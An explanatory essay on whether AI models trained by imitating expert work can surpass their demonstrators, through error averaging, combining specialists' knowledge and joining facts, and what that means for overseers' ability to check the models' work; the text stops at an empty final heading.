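# AI trained on expert work: whether it can exceed human comprehension, and what follows for oversight

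## The argument and the terms it uses

Imitation learning trains a model on examples of work that people have already done. Developers gather the examples, such as a few million translated sentences, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to what the people in the examples produced. Researchers call those people demonstrators. No one writes down the rules of good translation. The result is a predictor that takes a new sentence and assigns probabilities to the translations a human might have written. A program then picks from those translations.

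Imitation is a common way to train AI systems. In the short essay *How common is imitation?*, Paul Christiano (2016), a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs and that transcription systems copy human transcribers. He called imitation a dominant way of training, though he said the field mostly didn't think of it in those terms. The point is now routinely made about language models. In the Google DeepMind paper *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) write that most language model training builds on imitation.

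### What the training does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the one the author really wrote. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

Loss(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, N is the number of tokens, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose a doctor has written "stop taking the" and her next word is "ibuprofen". If the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. Adjusting the parameters to raise the probability to 0.6 reduces this to about 0.51. Training repeats such adjustments across an enormous amount of text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) identifies the formula with behaviour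 cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a model learns to reproduce the action an expert took in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. If seventy doctors out of a hundred write "ibuprofen" at that point and thirty write "aspirin", the loss is lowest when the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.7 and "aspirin" 0.3, whichever group is right. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Tom Cunningham (2023) similarly observes that the computer in his formal model of the process learns to predict human responses and learns about the world only through them.

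Developers usually train a language model in stages, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues survey in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast and mixed body of text, most of it written by people who did not know it would serve as a demonstration. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues this training on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, which skilled people may have written for this training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, whether or not anyone demonstrated it.

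Fine-tuning is the last stage of training that counts as imitation. Cunningham includes fine-tuning on custom-written answers because the model is still predicting what a particular group of people would write. Training on ratings is different because the target is how people judge an answer, rather than how they would write one. The reward can also come from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for code. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose training ends with a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt has a correctness check that a program can run.

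The imitation stages still matter, because they teach the model to make attempts that reinforcement learning can build on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". This creates demand for expert data, meaning examples, answers, tasks or grading criteria from highly skilled people.

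### The argument

An overseer is the person responsible for judging, correcting or approving a model's work. The worry about overseers runs like this:

1. A model trained on expert work can match very capable people at some tasks.
2. It may come to exceed them.
3. Many overseers cannot follow even what the experts do.
4. Supervision relies on overseers checking the model's work.
5. So supervision may weaken as models improve.

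A model trained on expert work doesn't automatically match the experts. When it writes a long answer, it has to continue from its own earlier words, and one mistake can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where another mistake is more likely. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe this compounding of errors as a known weakness of pure next-token training. At 99 per cent reliability per step, and with no way to recover from a mistake, a model would complete a hundred-step task correctly about 37 per cent of the time. Some researchers have suspected that this is a fundamental limit, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* argues that it isn't, and attributes the trouble seen in practice to things developers can improve, such as the model's architecture, the data and the optimisation. If that is right, compounding errors may delay models in reaching expert level, but they don't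 rule it out.

The argument does not require a model to exceed the experts. A model might do so by averaging out their individual errors, pooling what different specialists know, or predicting beyond the cases they covered.

A model trained on tax lawyers' answers might be exactly as good as those lawyers. If a bakery owner who has never read a tax statute asks it how to arrange the sale of her second shop, she becomes its overseer. She couldn't have judged the lawyers' advice either, but they had licences, insurers and colleagues to back it. People tend to use such a model because experts are expensive or busy, so the person checking its work will usually be less skilled than the people who supplied the training data.

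A comprehension gap is the distance between what a model can do and what its overseers can follow. It opens for ordinary overseers as soon as a model matches experts, but for the best human experts only once a model has passed them. The difference matters because the bakery owner can pay a tax lawyer to tell her whether the advice is sound, but if even the best lawyers can't follow it, she has no one to ask.

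*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a proposal for supervising models with superhuman knowledge, describes how overseers who lack the model's knowledge may approve plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they can't see. People could train the model to answer the overseers' questions about a plan, but only on questions that people can answer themselves. The proposal is about very advanced systems, but the bakery owner is in much the same position today with a model of no more than human ability, except that somebody knows the answers she lacks.

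### Producing, checking and comprehending

How far supervision weakens depends on whether an overseer must be able to solve a problem, check a solution or comprehend it. These abilities are easy to confuse, but sudoku shows how they differ. Solving a hard puzzle takes skill and perhaps an hour. Checking a finished grid takes a minute and hardly any skill, since each row, column and box must contain the digits one to nine and the printed clues must still be in place. Comprehending the solution means being able to explain why a 7 had to go in a particular corner and to use the same trick on another puzzle. A person can check a grid, or even fill it in correctly by trial and error, without comprehending the solution.

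Checking a piece of work means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. If all expert work could be checked as easily as a sudoku solution, gaps in the overseer's comprehension would be little more than a nuisance. Code with a very thorough test suite comes close, but most expert work does not. No quick procedure establishes that a treatment plan or a merger agreement is right, and the usual way to check such work is to follow its reasoning, which requires comprehension.

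80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* gives a good example of the dilemma. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseers can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand the argument, and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for them. Approving the design and waiting does provide a check, but only after the consequences have occurred. That is tolerable when a bad outcome would be easy to see and do little harm, but a poor idea when the harm would be serious and hard to detect.

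People can often recognise good work they could not have produced, which is somewhat reassuring. Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people use in forming judgments without having conscious access to it. For example, most people can tell that a picture is pretty even though few can paint one. He cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which a model learned to summarise text from human ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He doubts that the comparison was fair, because it wasn't clear that the human summarisers had been trying to satisfy the same criteria as the raters. The preference also doesn't show that the model's summaries were accurate, since readers can like a summary that gets its source wrong, especially if they haven't read the source.

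### Four grades of superhuman

"Exceeding the experts" can mean beating a typical expert, all of them put together, or something in between. Cunningham separates four grades. In his notation, a is the right answer to a question, âᵢ is person i's answer, and E is the average over all the questions. A model reaches a grade if its mean squared error is no larger than the error listed for that grade in the table.

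| Grade | Whom the model has to equal or beat | Error to beat | In the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | average over people of E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 8 |
| Medium | the averaged answer | E[(a − average of âᵢ)²] | 4 |
| Strong | the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 8 |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 0 |

Suppose two experts each answer two questions, and the right answer to both is 10. Expert A answers 10 and then 14, and Expert B answers 14 and then 10. Each has one squared error of 0 and one of 16, for a mean of 8, so the average expert and the best single expert both score 8. Averaging their answers gives 12 on each question, for a mean squared error of 4. Picking the better expert on each question gives an error of 0.

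A model that answers 11 both times errs by 1 on each question, so its mean squared error is 1. That is lower than 8, 4 and 8, so the model is superhuman in the weak, medium and strong senses. It fails the super-strong test because, on each question, one of the experts was exactly right.

As Cunningham notes, either the medium or the strong grade can be the harder one to meet. In this example, the averaged answer is harder to beat than the best person. If A had been right both times and B wrong by 4 both times, the averaged answer would still score 4, but the best person would score 0 and be harder to beat.

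"Exceeding the demonstrators" normally means the strong grade, which is a higher score than the best single demonstrator in the training data. (Research papers call this "transcendence".) For oversight, this is very far from super-strong. The model that answers 11 is better than either expert overall, but on every question somebody has a better answer. An overseer who knew which expert to ask could correct it every time, though knowing that takes considerable skill. A model at this grade hasn't yet surpassed all humans on any particular question.

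Cunningham thinks imitation can easily produce the first three grades, and that the interesting question is whether it can produce the super-strong one. Writing in 2023, he found little evidence either way, which he attributes partly to how models are tested. Many benchmarks use human labels as the answer key, so a model is marked wrong when it gives the right answer and the label is wrong. Such benchmarks can't show when a model has surpassed the people who wrote them.

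None of the grades measures comprehension. A super-strong sudoku program need not worry its overseers, because they could check every grid. But in a field where checking an answer means following the reasoning, even a model that was only strong could produce work that most of its overseers couldn't follow.

### The older expectation

Before large language models, a common view was that a system trained by imitation would stop at roughly human level. The most careful statement of this view is in Christiano's writing on apprenticeship learning, in which an expert demonstrates a task and an AI system copies the behaviour. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* distinguishes two kinds of learner. A liberal learner tries to work out the expert's goals and may then pursue them by quite different means. A conservative learner must do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large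 class, so it ends up copying the expert closely. Christiano works with the conservative version and concludes that before the system can do a task, a human must be able to do it "in substantially the same way".

If that held for today's models, it would settle half of the worry about oversight. Some human could do whatever the system did, in much the same way, and so could presumably follow it. The best experts would never face a comprehension gap, though the bakery owner still would.

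But the restriction was partly Christiano's choice, because he was unwilling to let a machine behave very differently from the expert on the basis of its guess about human goals. He does describe a hard ceiling for one method, a 2004 scheme by Abbeel and Ng. In that scheme, one program learns to tell the human's behaviour from the machine's, and another searches for behaviour that the first can't tell apart from the human's. If the machine scored higher than the human, the first program could tell them apart by the score. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* concludes that the scheme will never outperform the expert and will also reproduce the expert's measurable quirks. Christiano still argued that a copy could go far beyond what unaided people can do if the expert being copied has AI assistants, though he called it a big open question how far.

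In *How common is imitation?*, he also wrote that the difficulty with scaling imitation methods is that they may simply stop working, not that they will become dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025) still defend the safety half of this view. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they go through six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. Whether anybody can check the imitator's work is a separate question, because a system with no tendency to harm anyone can still give the bakery owner a bad tax plan.

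In Cunningham's model, the ceiling holds when a computer learns from one person whose answers are perfectly consistent. If she writes down everything she has observed, and the computer starts from the same assumptions about the world as she does, it will give her answer to every question, mistakes included. If she writes down only part of what she has seen, it will do worse than she does. But if her answers vary at random from one occasion to the next, a computer that sees enough of them will do better than she does, because the variation averages out. If a second person has observed different things and also writes only about what he has seen, the computer will outperform them both. Language models learn from a very large number of inconsistent people, so they don't meet the condition for the ceiling.

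## Outperforming demonstrators by removing their errors

When demonstrators are inconsistent, a model can outperform them, but not by imitation alone, because a model that copied them perfectly would be just as inconsistent.

### The ceiling on pure imitation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this observation into a short proof. Suppose k experts answer questions, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Each question in the training data goes to an expert picked at random, so the answers follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

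f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

With unlimited data, and no limit on what the model can represent, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is f̄ itself. To measure how good it is, give every answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let R(f) be the average reward for answers drawn from f. Then

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The equality holds because an average reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards. The inequality holds because the average of several numbers can't exceed the largest. If three doctors are right 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator of all three is right 70 per cent of the time, which only just meets the weakest of Cunningham's four grades.

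The proof assumes that questions go to experts at random. In real text, tax lawyers write much of the tax advice, and a model can then outperform its best demonstrator by pooling what specialists know, which is a separate mechanism from removing their errors.

### How a low temperature acts as a vote

The temperature, written τ, controls how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the program draws each answer as often as its probability indicates. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences:

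p_τ(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′|x)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Language models normally use this form. Zhang and colleagues' formula has exp(p/τ) where this one has a power. The two give different numbers at ordinary temperatures, but as τ approaches 0, both put all the probability on the most probable answer.

If each expert has one fixed answer to a question, then f̄(y|x) is the share of experts who give answer y, and the program picks the answer with the largest share. The paper calls this a majority vote, though the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer.

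Consider two questions, each with four possible answers. On the first, each expert gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. On the second, the experts share a misconception, so each gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right one with probability 0.35, and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The table shows how often the model is right.

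| Temperature | Errors spread evenly | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 7% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

When trained on the answers of mediocre experts, the same procedure produces a model that is perfect on one question and hopeless on the other. You can't tell from the model's probabilities which kind of question it is answering.

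Zhang and colleagues state that a model always beats its best demonstrator below some temperature if and only if f_max, the model that always takes the most probable answer, beats that demonstrator: R(f_max) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ). This depends on whether the demonstrators' most common answer is good often enough.

They prove that it is in two idealised cases. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but picks at random with probability ε. If there are m possible answers and only one is best, she gives the best one with probability (1 − ε) + ε/m and each of the others with probability ε/m. With four answers and ε = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, as in the table. The best answer is her most likely one as long as ε is below 1.

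In the other case, each of k experts is perfect in one field and guesses at random in the rest. The guesses spread evenly across the answers, so the one specialist's answer gives the best answer 1/k more probability than any other. With ten experts and four possible answers, the best answer gets 0.325 and each wrong answer gets 0.225. The model can outperform every expert only if the test covers at least two fields, because in a single field the specialist is already perfect.

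Both proofs assume that people who don't know the answer spread their guesses evenly. This is a strong assumption, and most doubts about this mechanism concern how often it holds.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure players' skill. They took about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character of the written moves. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

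To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at each of three difficulty levels. They had rated those levels on Lichess by matching them against other bots. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first nearer 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent against them. These two models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its players.

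The researchers also examined where the improvement came from, using 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players. At each turn, they compared the move the model made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves drawn at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

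That is roughly what one would expect if the vote works by removing blunders. A weak player may play passably for twenty moves and then lose the queen, but different weak players make that mistake in different positions. The model is still a modest player, since it misses the engine's top move more than two-thirds of the time.

"Vote" is partly a figure of speech. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so there are no past moves to count. The network has to estimate from similar positions what players would probably do. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They found that positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together in the network's internal representation.

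They attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of variety in its training games. A player rated 1000, they say, resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a careless player rated 2000. They measured how widely players' moves varied in a few thousand common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation, but the pattern comes from only three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It's also possible that a network of that size, playing without a board, can't get much above 1500 whatever games it learns from.

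An earlier project makes the second explanation more plausible. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. It reports that every model plays above the level of its training games, and compares the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That model's Lichess page has shown a rapid rating of 1510. If the model trained on 1900-rated players also exceeds them, then 1500 is not the point where players become too uniform for a vote to help. Maia works from the board rather than from a string of moves, which may be why it surpassed stronger players.

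A later chess model provides related evidence, but it doesn't cleanly repeat the experiment. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a model with 210 million parameters, trained on about a billion games between players rated 1800 or more. The model always plays its most probable legal move, and it scored 1837 against a strength-limited version of Stockfish. That score isn't on the Lichess scale, so we can't use it to determine whether the model outperformed the players it learned from. Badanin also cut each game once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left, which removed many of the worst human mistakes before training.

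Averaging out human errors is a defect in a chess program meant to play like a human. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model with no information about the clock plays too strongly when humans are short of time and playing worst. Some of the errors that averaging removes may therefore come from haste, and the same player might have avoided them with more time.

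### Beyond chess

Chess players' errors are only partly independent, and nobody knows exactly how independent they are. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using simulated experts and fictional facts. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each expert a copy in which some facts were wrong. The errors were substitutions of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers then generated short paragraphs stating each expert's beliefs and trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on ten million of these paragraphs.

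With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed over 80 per cent of the test sentences correctly when it always took the most probable word. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20 per cent.

On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the correct answer. The other 80 pick wrong answers at random. If there are 200 wrong answers to choose from, each gets less than half a vote on average, so the correct answer wins easily. This works because the experiment was designed to make the experts' errors independent, but Abreu and colleagues note that in reality non-experts often share misconceptions.

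Removing errors by majority vote also requires demonstrations that contain usable answers. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) used a language model as the expert on grade-school mathematics problems and set its temperature to 4, so high that its solutions often broke down into random characters. A student model that simply imitated these solutions scored below the 9 per cent it had achieved before training.

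In ordinary language, unlike in chess, experts can give the same answer in different words, which can hide a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors recommend the right drug, but in three different wordings used by 20 doctors each, while the other 40 recommend the wrong drug in identical words. A model that always chooses the most probable wording will recommend the wrong drug, even though most of the doctors were right. One remedy is to have the model produce several complete answers and choose the most common conclusion, regardless of wording.

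Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that removing noise helps outside chess. But the test didn't compare the models with the people they learned from, so it doesn't show that the models outperform those people.

### When the demonstrators share their errors

In practice, people often make the same mistakes, so a vote doesn't always remove them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move in chess that, according to their models, people stop playing only at a rating of around 1500. A vote among weaker players would pick it every time. The researchers also found that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, so even terrible blunders can be common enough to survive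 a vote.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about an AI mathematics competition, gives it for repeated attempts by one model:

Effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. When ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. When ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and either a hundred or a million are worth about 3.3.

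*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the same limit as a variance. If each voter is right with probability p and the correlation between voters is ρ, the variance of the share who are right tends towards p(1 − p)ρ, rather than zero, as the crowd grows. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.25. So although 70 per cent of voters are right on average, most of them can be wrong on many questions, and adding voters doesn't help with those. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 language models, likewise finds that shared errors leave even large committees with some error.

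*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, the score the vote had to match for Cunningham's super-strong grade. It also fell short of the strong grade.

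These studies count the votes of finished models, while a model trained on human work combines human votes during training. The same arithmetic applies to both, but language models may share more errors than people do because they learn from much of the same text. The figures from Colombian law therefore show the harm correlation can do, but they are a poor estimate of how correlated errors are among human experts such as tax lawyers. They apply more directly when developers train a new model on the output of older ones.

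### How much there is to gain from very good demonstrators

A vote can only remove errors that people make. If experts are right 40 per cent of the time and their errors are spread across different wrong answers, a vote can raise accuracy by up to 60 percentage points. If they are right 97 per cent of the time, it can add at most 3 points, and fewer if they share some of the errors.

Better demonstrators also seem to vary less. *UniMaia* (2026) finds that the moves of higher-rated chess players are easier to predict, and attributes this to their greater consistency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate language models are substantially more likely to share errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a related finding by Costello and colleagues that polling a model's own attempts helps less as its single attempts get better.

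Psychologists have run a version of this experiment on human professionals since the 1950s. They take one judge, such as a doctor who estimates how ill patients are from a few measurements, fit a simple equation to her past judgments, and then use the equation in her place. The equation weighs the measurements roughly as she does, but it applies the same weights every time, while her judgment varies from day to day.

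Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind covering 52 tasks. They measure accuracy as the correlation between judgments and outcomes. Leaving aside any knowledge that a simple equation can't capture, their framework gives

Judge's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ

Equation's accuracy = G · Rₑ

Gain = G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ)

G is how closely the judge's weighting matches the best one, Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is, and Rₛ is how consistently she applies her own weighting. If G · Rₑ is 0.5, replacing a judge whose consistency is 0.8 gains 0.1, but replacing one whose consistency is 0.95 gains only 0.025.

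The equations beat the judges in most of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was smaller for experts (0.03) than for novices (0.12), as the formula would predict if experts are more consistent. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann conclude that there is no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference. When they corrected for measurement error, the estimated gains grew and the pattern changed. These results therefore weakly support the idea that skilled people's judgments contain less noise to remove.

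Combining skilled doctors' independent judgments can remove some of their errors. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms by majority vote and similar rules, and the combined decisions beat the best single radiologist. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that a group beat its best member only when the members were about equally good, and that the best reader did better alone when their skill differed too much.

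A model trained on excellent radiologists might therefore beat every one of them by a modest margin because it makes fewer slips. Its reading of each scan would usually be one that some of the radiologists would also have given. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect provides no evidence that a model could produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". The chess programs that play far better than any human reached that level through search and, in some cases, by playing against themselves.

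Removing noise therefore does little to open a comprehension gap between the AI and the best human experts. A patient who can't read a scan is no better able to judge the advice than before, though the advice is right more often.

The model's work may still get harder to check in one respect, because the errors left after a vote are the ones most demonstrators make, and an overseer from the same profession is likely to make them too. If most radiologists misread a certain shadow, a model trained on their readings and run at a low temperature will misread it nearly every time. Asking the model again will produce the same answer, and a radiologist asked to check it will probably agree.

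## Combining what different specialists know

A majority vote can't correct a misconception that most people share, but most people don't write about most subjects. Tax lawyers write a lot about tax and very little about X-rays, so a model that predicts what people write about X-rays will mostly predict what radiologists write. Lawyers' misconceptions about X-rays will have little effect on its predictions. Abreu and colleagues use the term skill selection for this tendency of the model to answer each question roughly as the relevant specialist would.

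Cunningham gives the example of an image model that learns to recognise tumours. A paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans in its training data, and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals'. The model could outperform both across the whole collection without reading any scan better than the relevant specialist does.

### What selection requires

Abreu and colleagues work out a condition for two experts, a and b. Write g(a|x) for the probability that a piece of training text about question x comes from expert a, and rₓ(a) for that expert's average reward on the question. A model that reproduces the training data perfectly then earns, on question x,

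g(a|x) · rₓ(a) + g(b|x) · rₓ(b)

Their theorem is that the model can outperform both experts only if

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

E is the average over the test questions. The first bracket is how much better a is than b at a question, and the second is how much more of the writing about that question comes from a than from b. So, on average, the expert who is better at a question must also write more about it.

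To beat a, the model has to gain from b's answers overall, so E[g(b|x) · (rₓ(b) − rₓ(a))] must be positive. To beat b, E[g(a|x) · (rₓ(a) − rₓ(b))] must also be positive. Adding the two inequalities proves the condition.

Suppose half of a test is about tax and half about medicine. A lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each scores 60 per cent overall. If each wrote 80 per cent of the training text on their own field and the other wrote the rest, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. If each wrote half the text on both fields, it scores 60 per cent. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text on the other's field, it scores 42 per cent, which is worse than either expert. These figures are for a temperature of 1, so selection doesn't need the low temperatures that a vote depends on.

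Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. Suppose the lawyer is right about medicine 80 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent, and everything else is as in the first case. The condition still holds, but the model scores 81 per cent, below the lawyer's 85. The doctor's occasional bad answers about tax lower the model's score more than her slightly better answers about medicine raise it.

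On some subjects, the people who write most are not the people who know most. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. He notes that in 2023 GPT-4 would answer a question about the characteristics of Virgos with a matter-of-fact list of traits, much as an astrologer would. He adds that fine-tuning on answers from paid writers who aren't specialists can undo some of the benefit of selection, because the model may then make less use of what specialists know. Developers can avoid this by paying specialists to write the answers.

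### The selection experiment

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues reused the network of fictional facts from their voting experiment. It contains about 25,000 people, places and other things, and 54,500 facts connecting them. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 groups, or fields, and made each simulated expert more reliable in some fields than in others. Each expert knew 1 per cent of all the facts in one set of runs and 10 per cent in another.

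They then varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. If an expert is right about a proportion s of the facts in a field, she writes down each fact in it with probability

α · s + (1 − α)

At α = 1, she writes nothing about a field in which she knows nothing, but at α = 0.8, the lowest value tested, she writes down a fifth of her beliefs about it, all of them wrong.

A GPT-2 model trained on a million of these experts' paragraphs became nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge if there were enough experts. Its accuracy rose with α. The number of experts matters partly because somebody has to know each fact. If each expert knew a random 1 per cent of the facts, 100 experts would leave about 37 per cent of the facts unknown to anyone, while 500 would leave less than 1 per cent.

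The experiment doesn't quite test the paper's claim that selection is a way around shared misconceptions. The experts' errors were independent, as in the voting experiment, so a vote could have removed many of them without selection.

A harder test would give all the non-experts the same wrong answer. Suppose each expert knows 1 per cent of the facts perfectly and is wrong about everything else. For every person who knows a given fact, 99 don't, so the right answer outnumbers the shared wrong one only if α is above about 0.99. People who don't know a subject would have to be about a hundred times less likely to write about it than people who do. If each expert knows 10 per cent of the facts, the threshold falls to about 0.89. People writing about medicine and tax law may be nearly that selective in technical journals, but probably not on public forums.

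With selection, some specialist could check each good answer. The bakery owner is no worse off than she would be with a model that knew only tax law, as long as she can tell which kind of specialist should check a given answer. But no single person can judge the model's work in all its fields.

### Joining facts that no one person holds

An AI model can also combine what two people know into an answer that neither could have given. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation", or more plainly, composition. House prices can illustrate a small case of it in Cunningham's formal model.

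Two estate agents both know that houses with a garden and a garage sell for £300,000. One also knows that houses with only a garage sell for £260,000, and the other knows that houses with only a garden sell for £280,000. Neither agent has sold a house with no garden and no garage. A model that has learned from both agents can estimate the price of such a house by subtracting £40,000 for the missing garden and £20,000 for the missing garage, which gives £240,000. The estimate is right if the two effects simply add up, as Cunningham's model assumes.

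Cunningham counts this among the few ways that imitation could reach his super-strong grade, because the model has a better answer than anyone it learned from. When he wrote, he hadn't found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could. One of the closest examples he gave was GPT-3, which did fairly well in Catalan although Catalan made up only 0.02 per cent of its training text. It could presumably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. He also thought that a model might translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, but he knew of no explicit confirmation.

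### The two-step experiment

Abreu and colleagues tested composition with two-step questions about their fictional network. One of their examples is "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" Answering it takes two facts:

1. The screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis is Ithryndor Glaciaris.
2. The award that Ithryndor Glaciaris received is the Xyphorian Starblossom.

Suppose a film expert knows who wrote the film but not which award the screenwriter won, and a prize expert knows who won the award but not that the winner wrote this film. Neither can answer the question.

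The researchers switched to a somewhat larger model for this task, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each simulated expert now knew a single field and made no mistakes about it. The training text included up to 80,000 two-step statements that combined facts from the same field, so that the model could learn what such statements look like. They then tested the model on questions that combined facts from two different fields.

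| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
| Answering directly, after training on facts in varied phrasing | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model could complete nearly all the individual facts correctly. When it failed on a two-step question, it usually had both facts it needed but didn't combine them.

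The paper offers a reason why a model might learn to join facts at all, which is that joining saves memory. If three facts in the network lead to a person and four lead away from her, those seven facts give rise to twelve two-step statements. A model can memorise all twelve, or it can store the seven facts and a general procedure for joining them. A learner that prefers the simpler solution will switch to joining when

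two-step statements in training ≥ single facts + cost of the joining procedure

In the experiment, 80,000 is well above 54,500, but the model was right only about a third of the time. Either joining facts is complicated for this type of network, or training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added two-step examples, but a specialist can supply only a limited number, because both facts have to lie in her own field. In preliminary trials, larger models helped only a little. Varying the wording of the two-step statements made no difference, and the small gain in the table came from varying the wording of the single facts.

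Writing out the intermediate step helped most. The model first names Ithryndor Glaciaris, and then only has to recall which award that person received. Each step is a question that one of the specialists could have answered, so writing them out separately turns composition into selection, according to the paper.

### Who can check a joined answer

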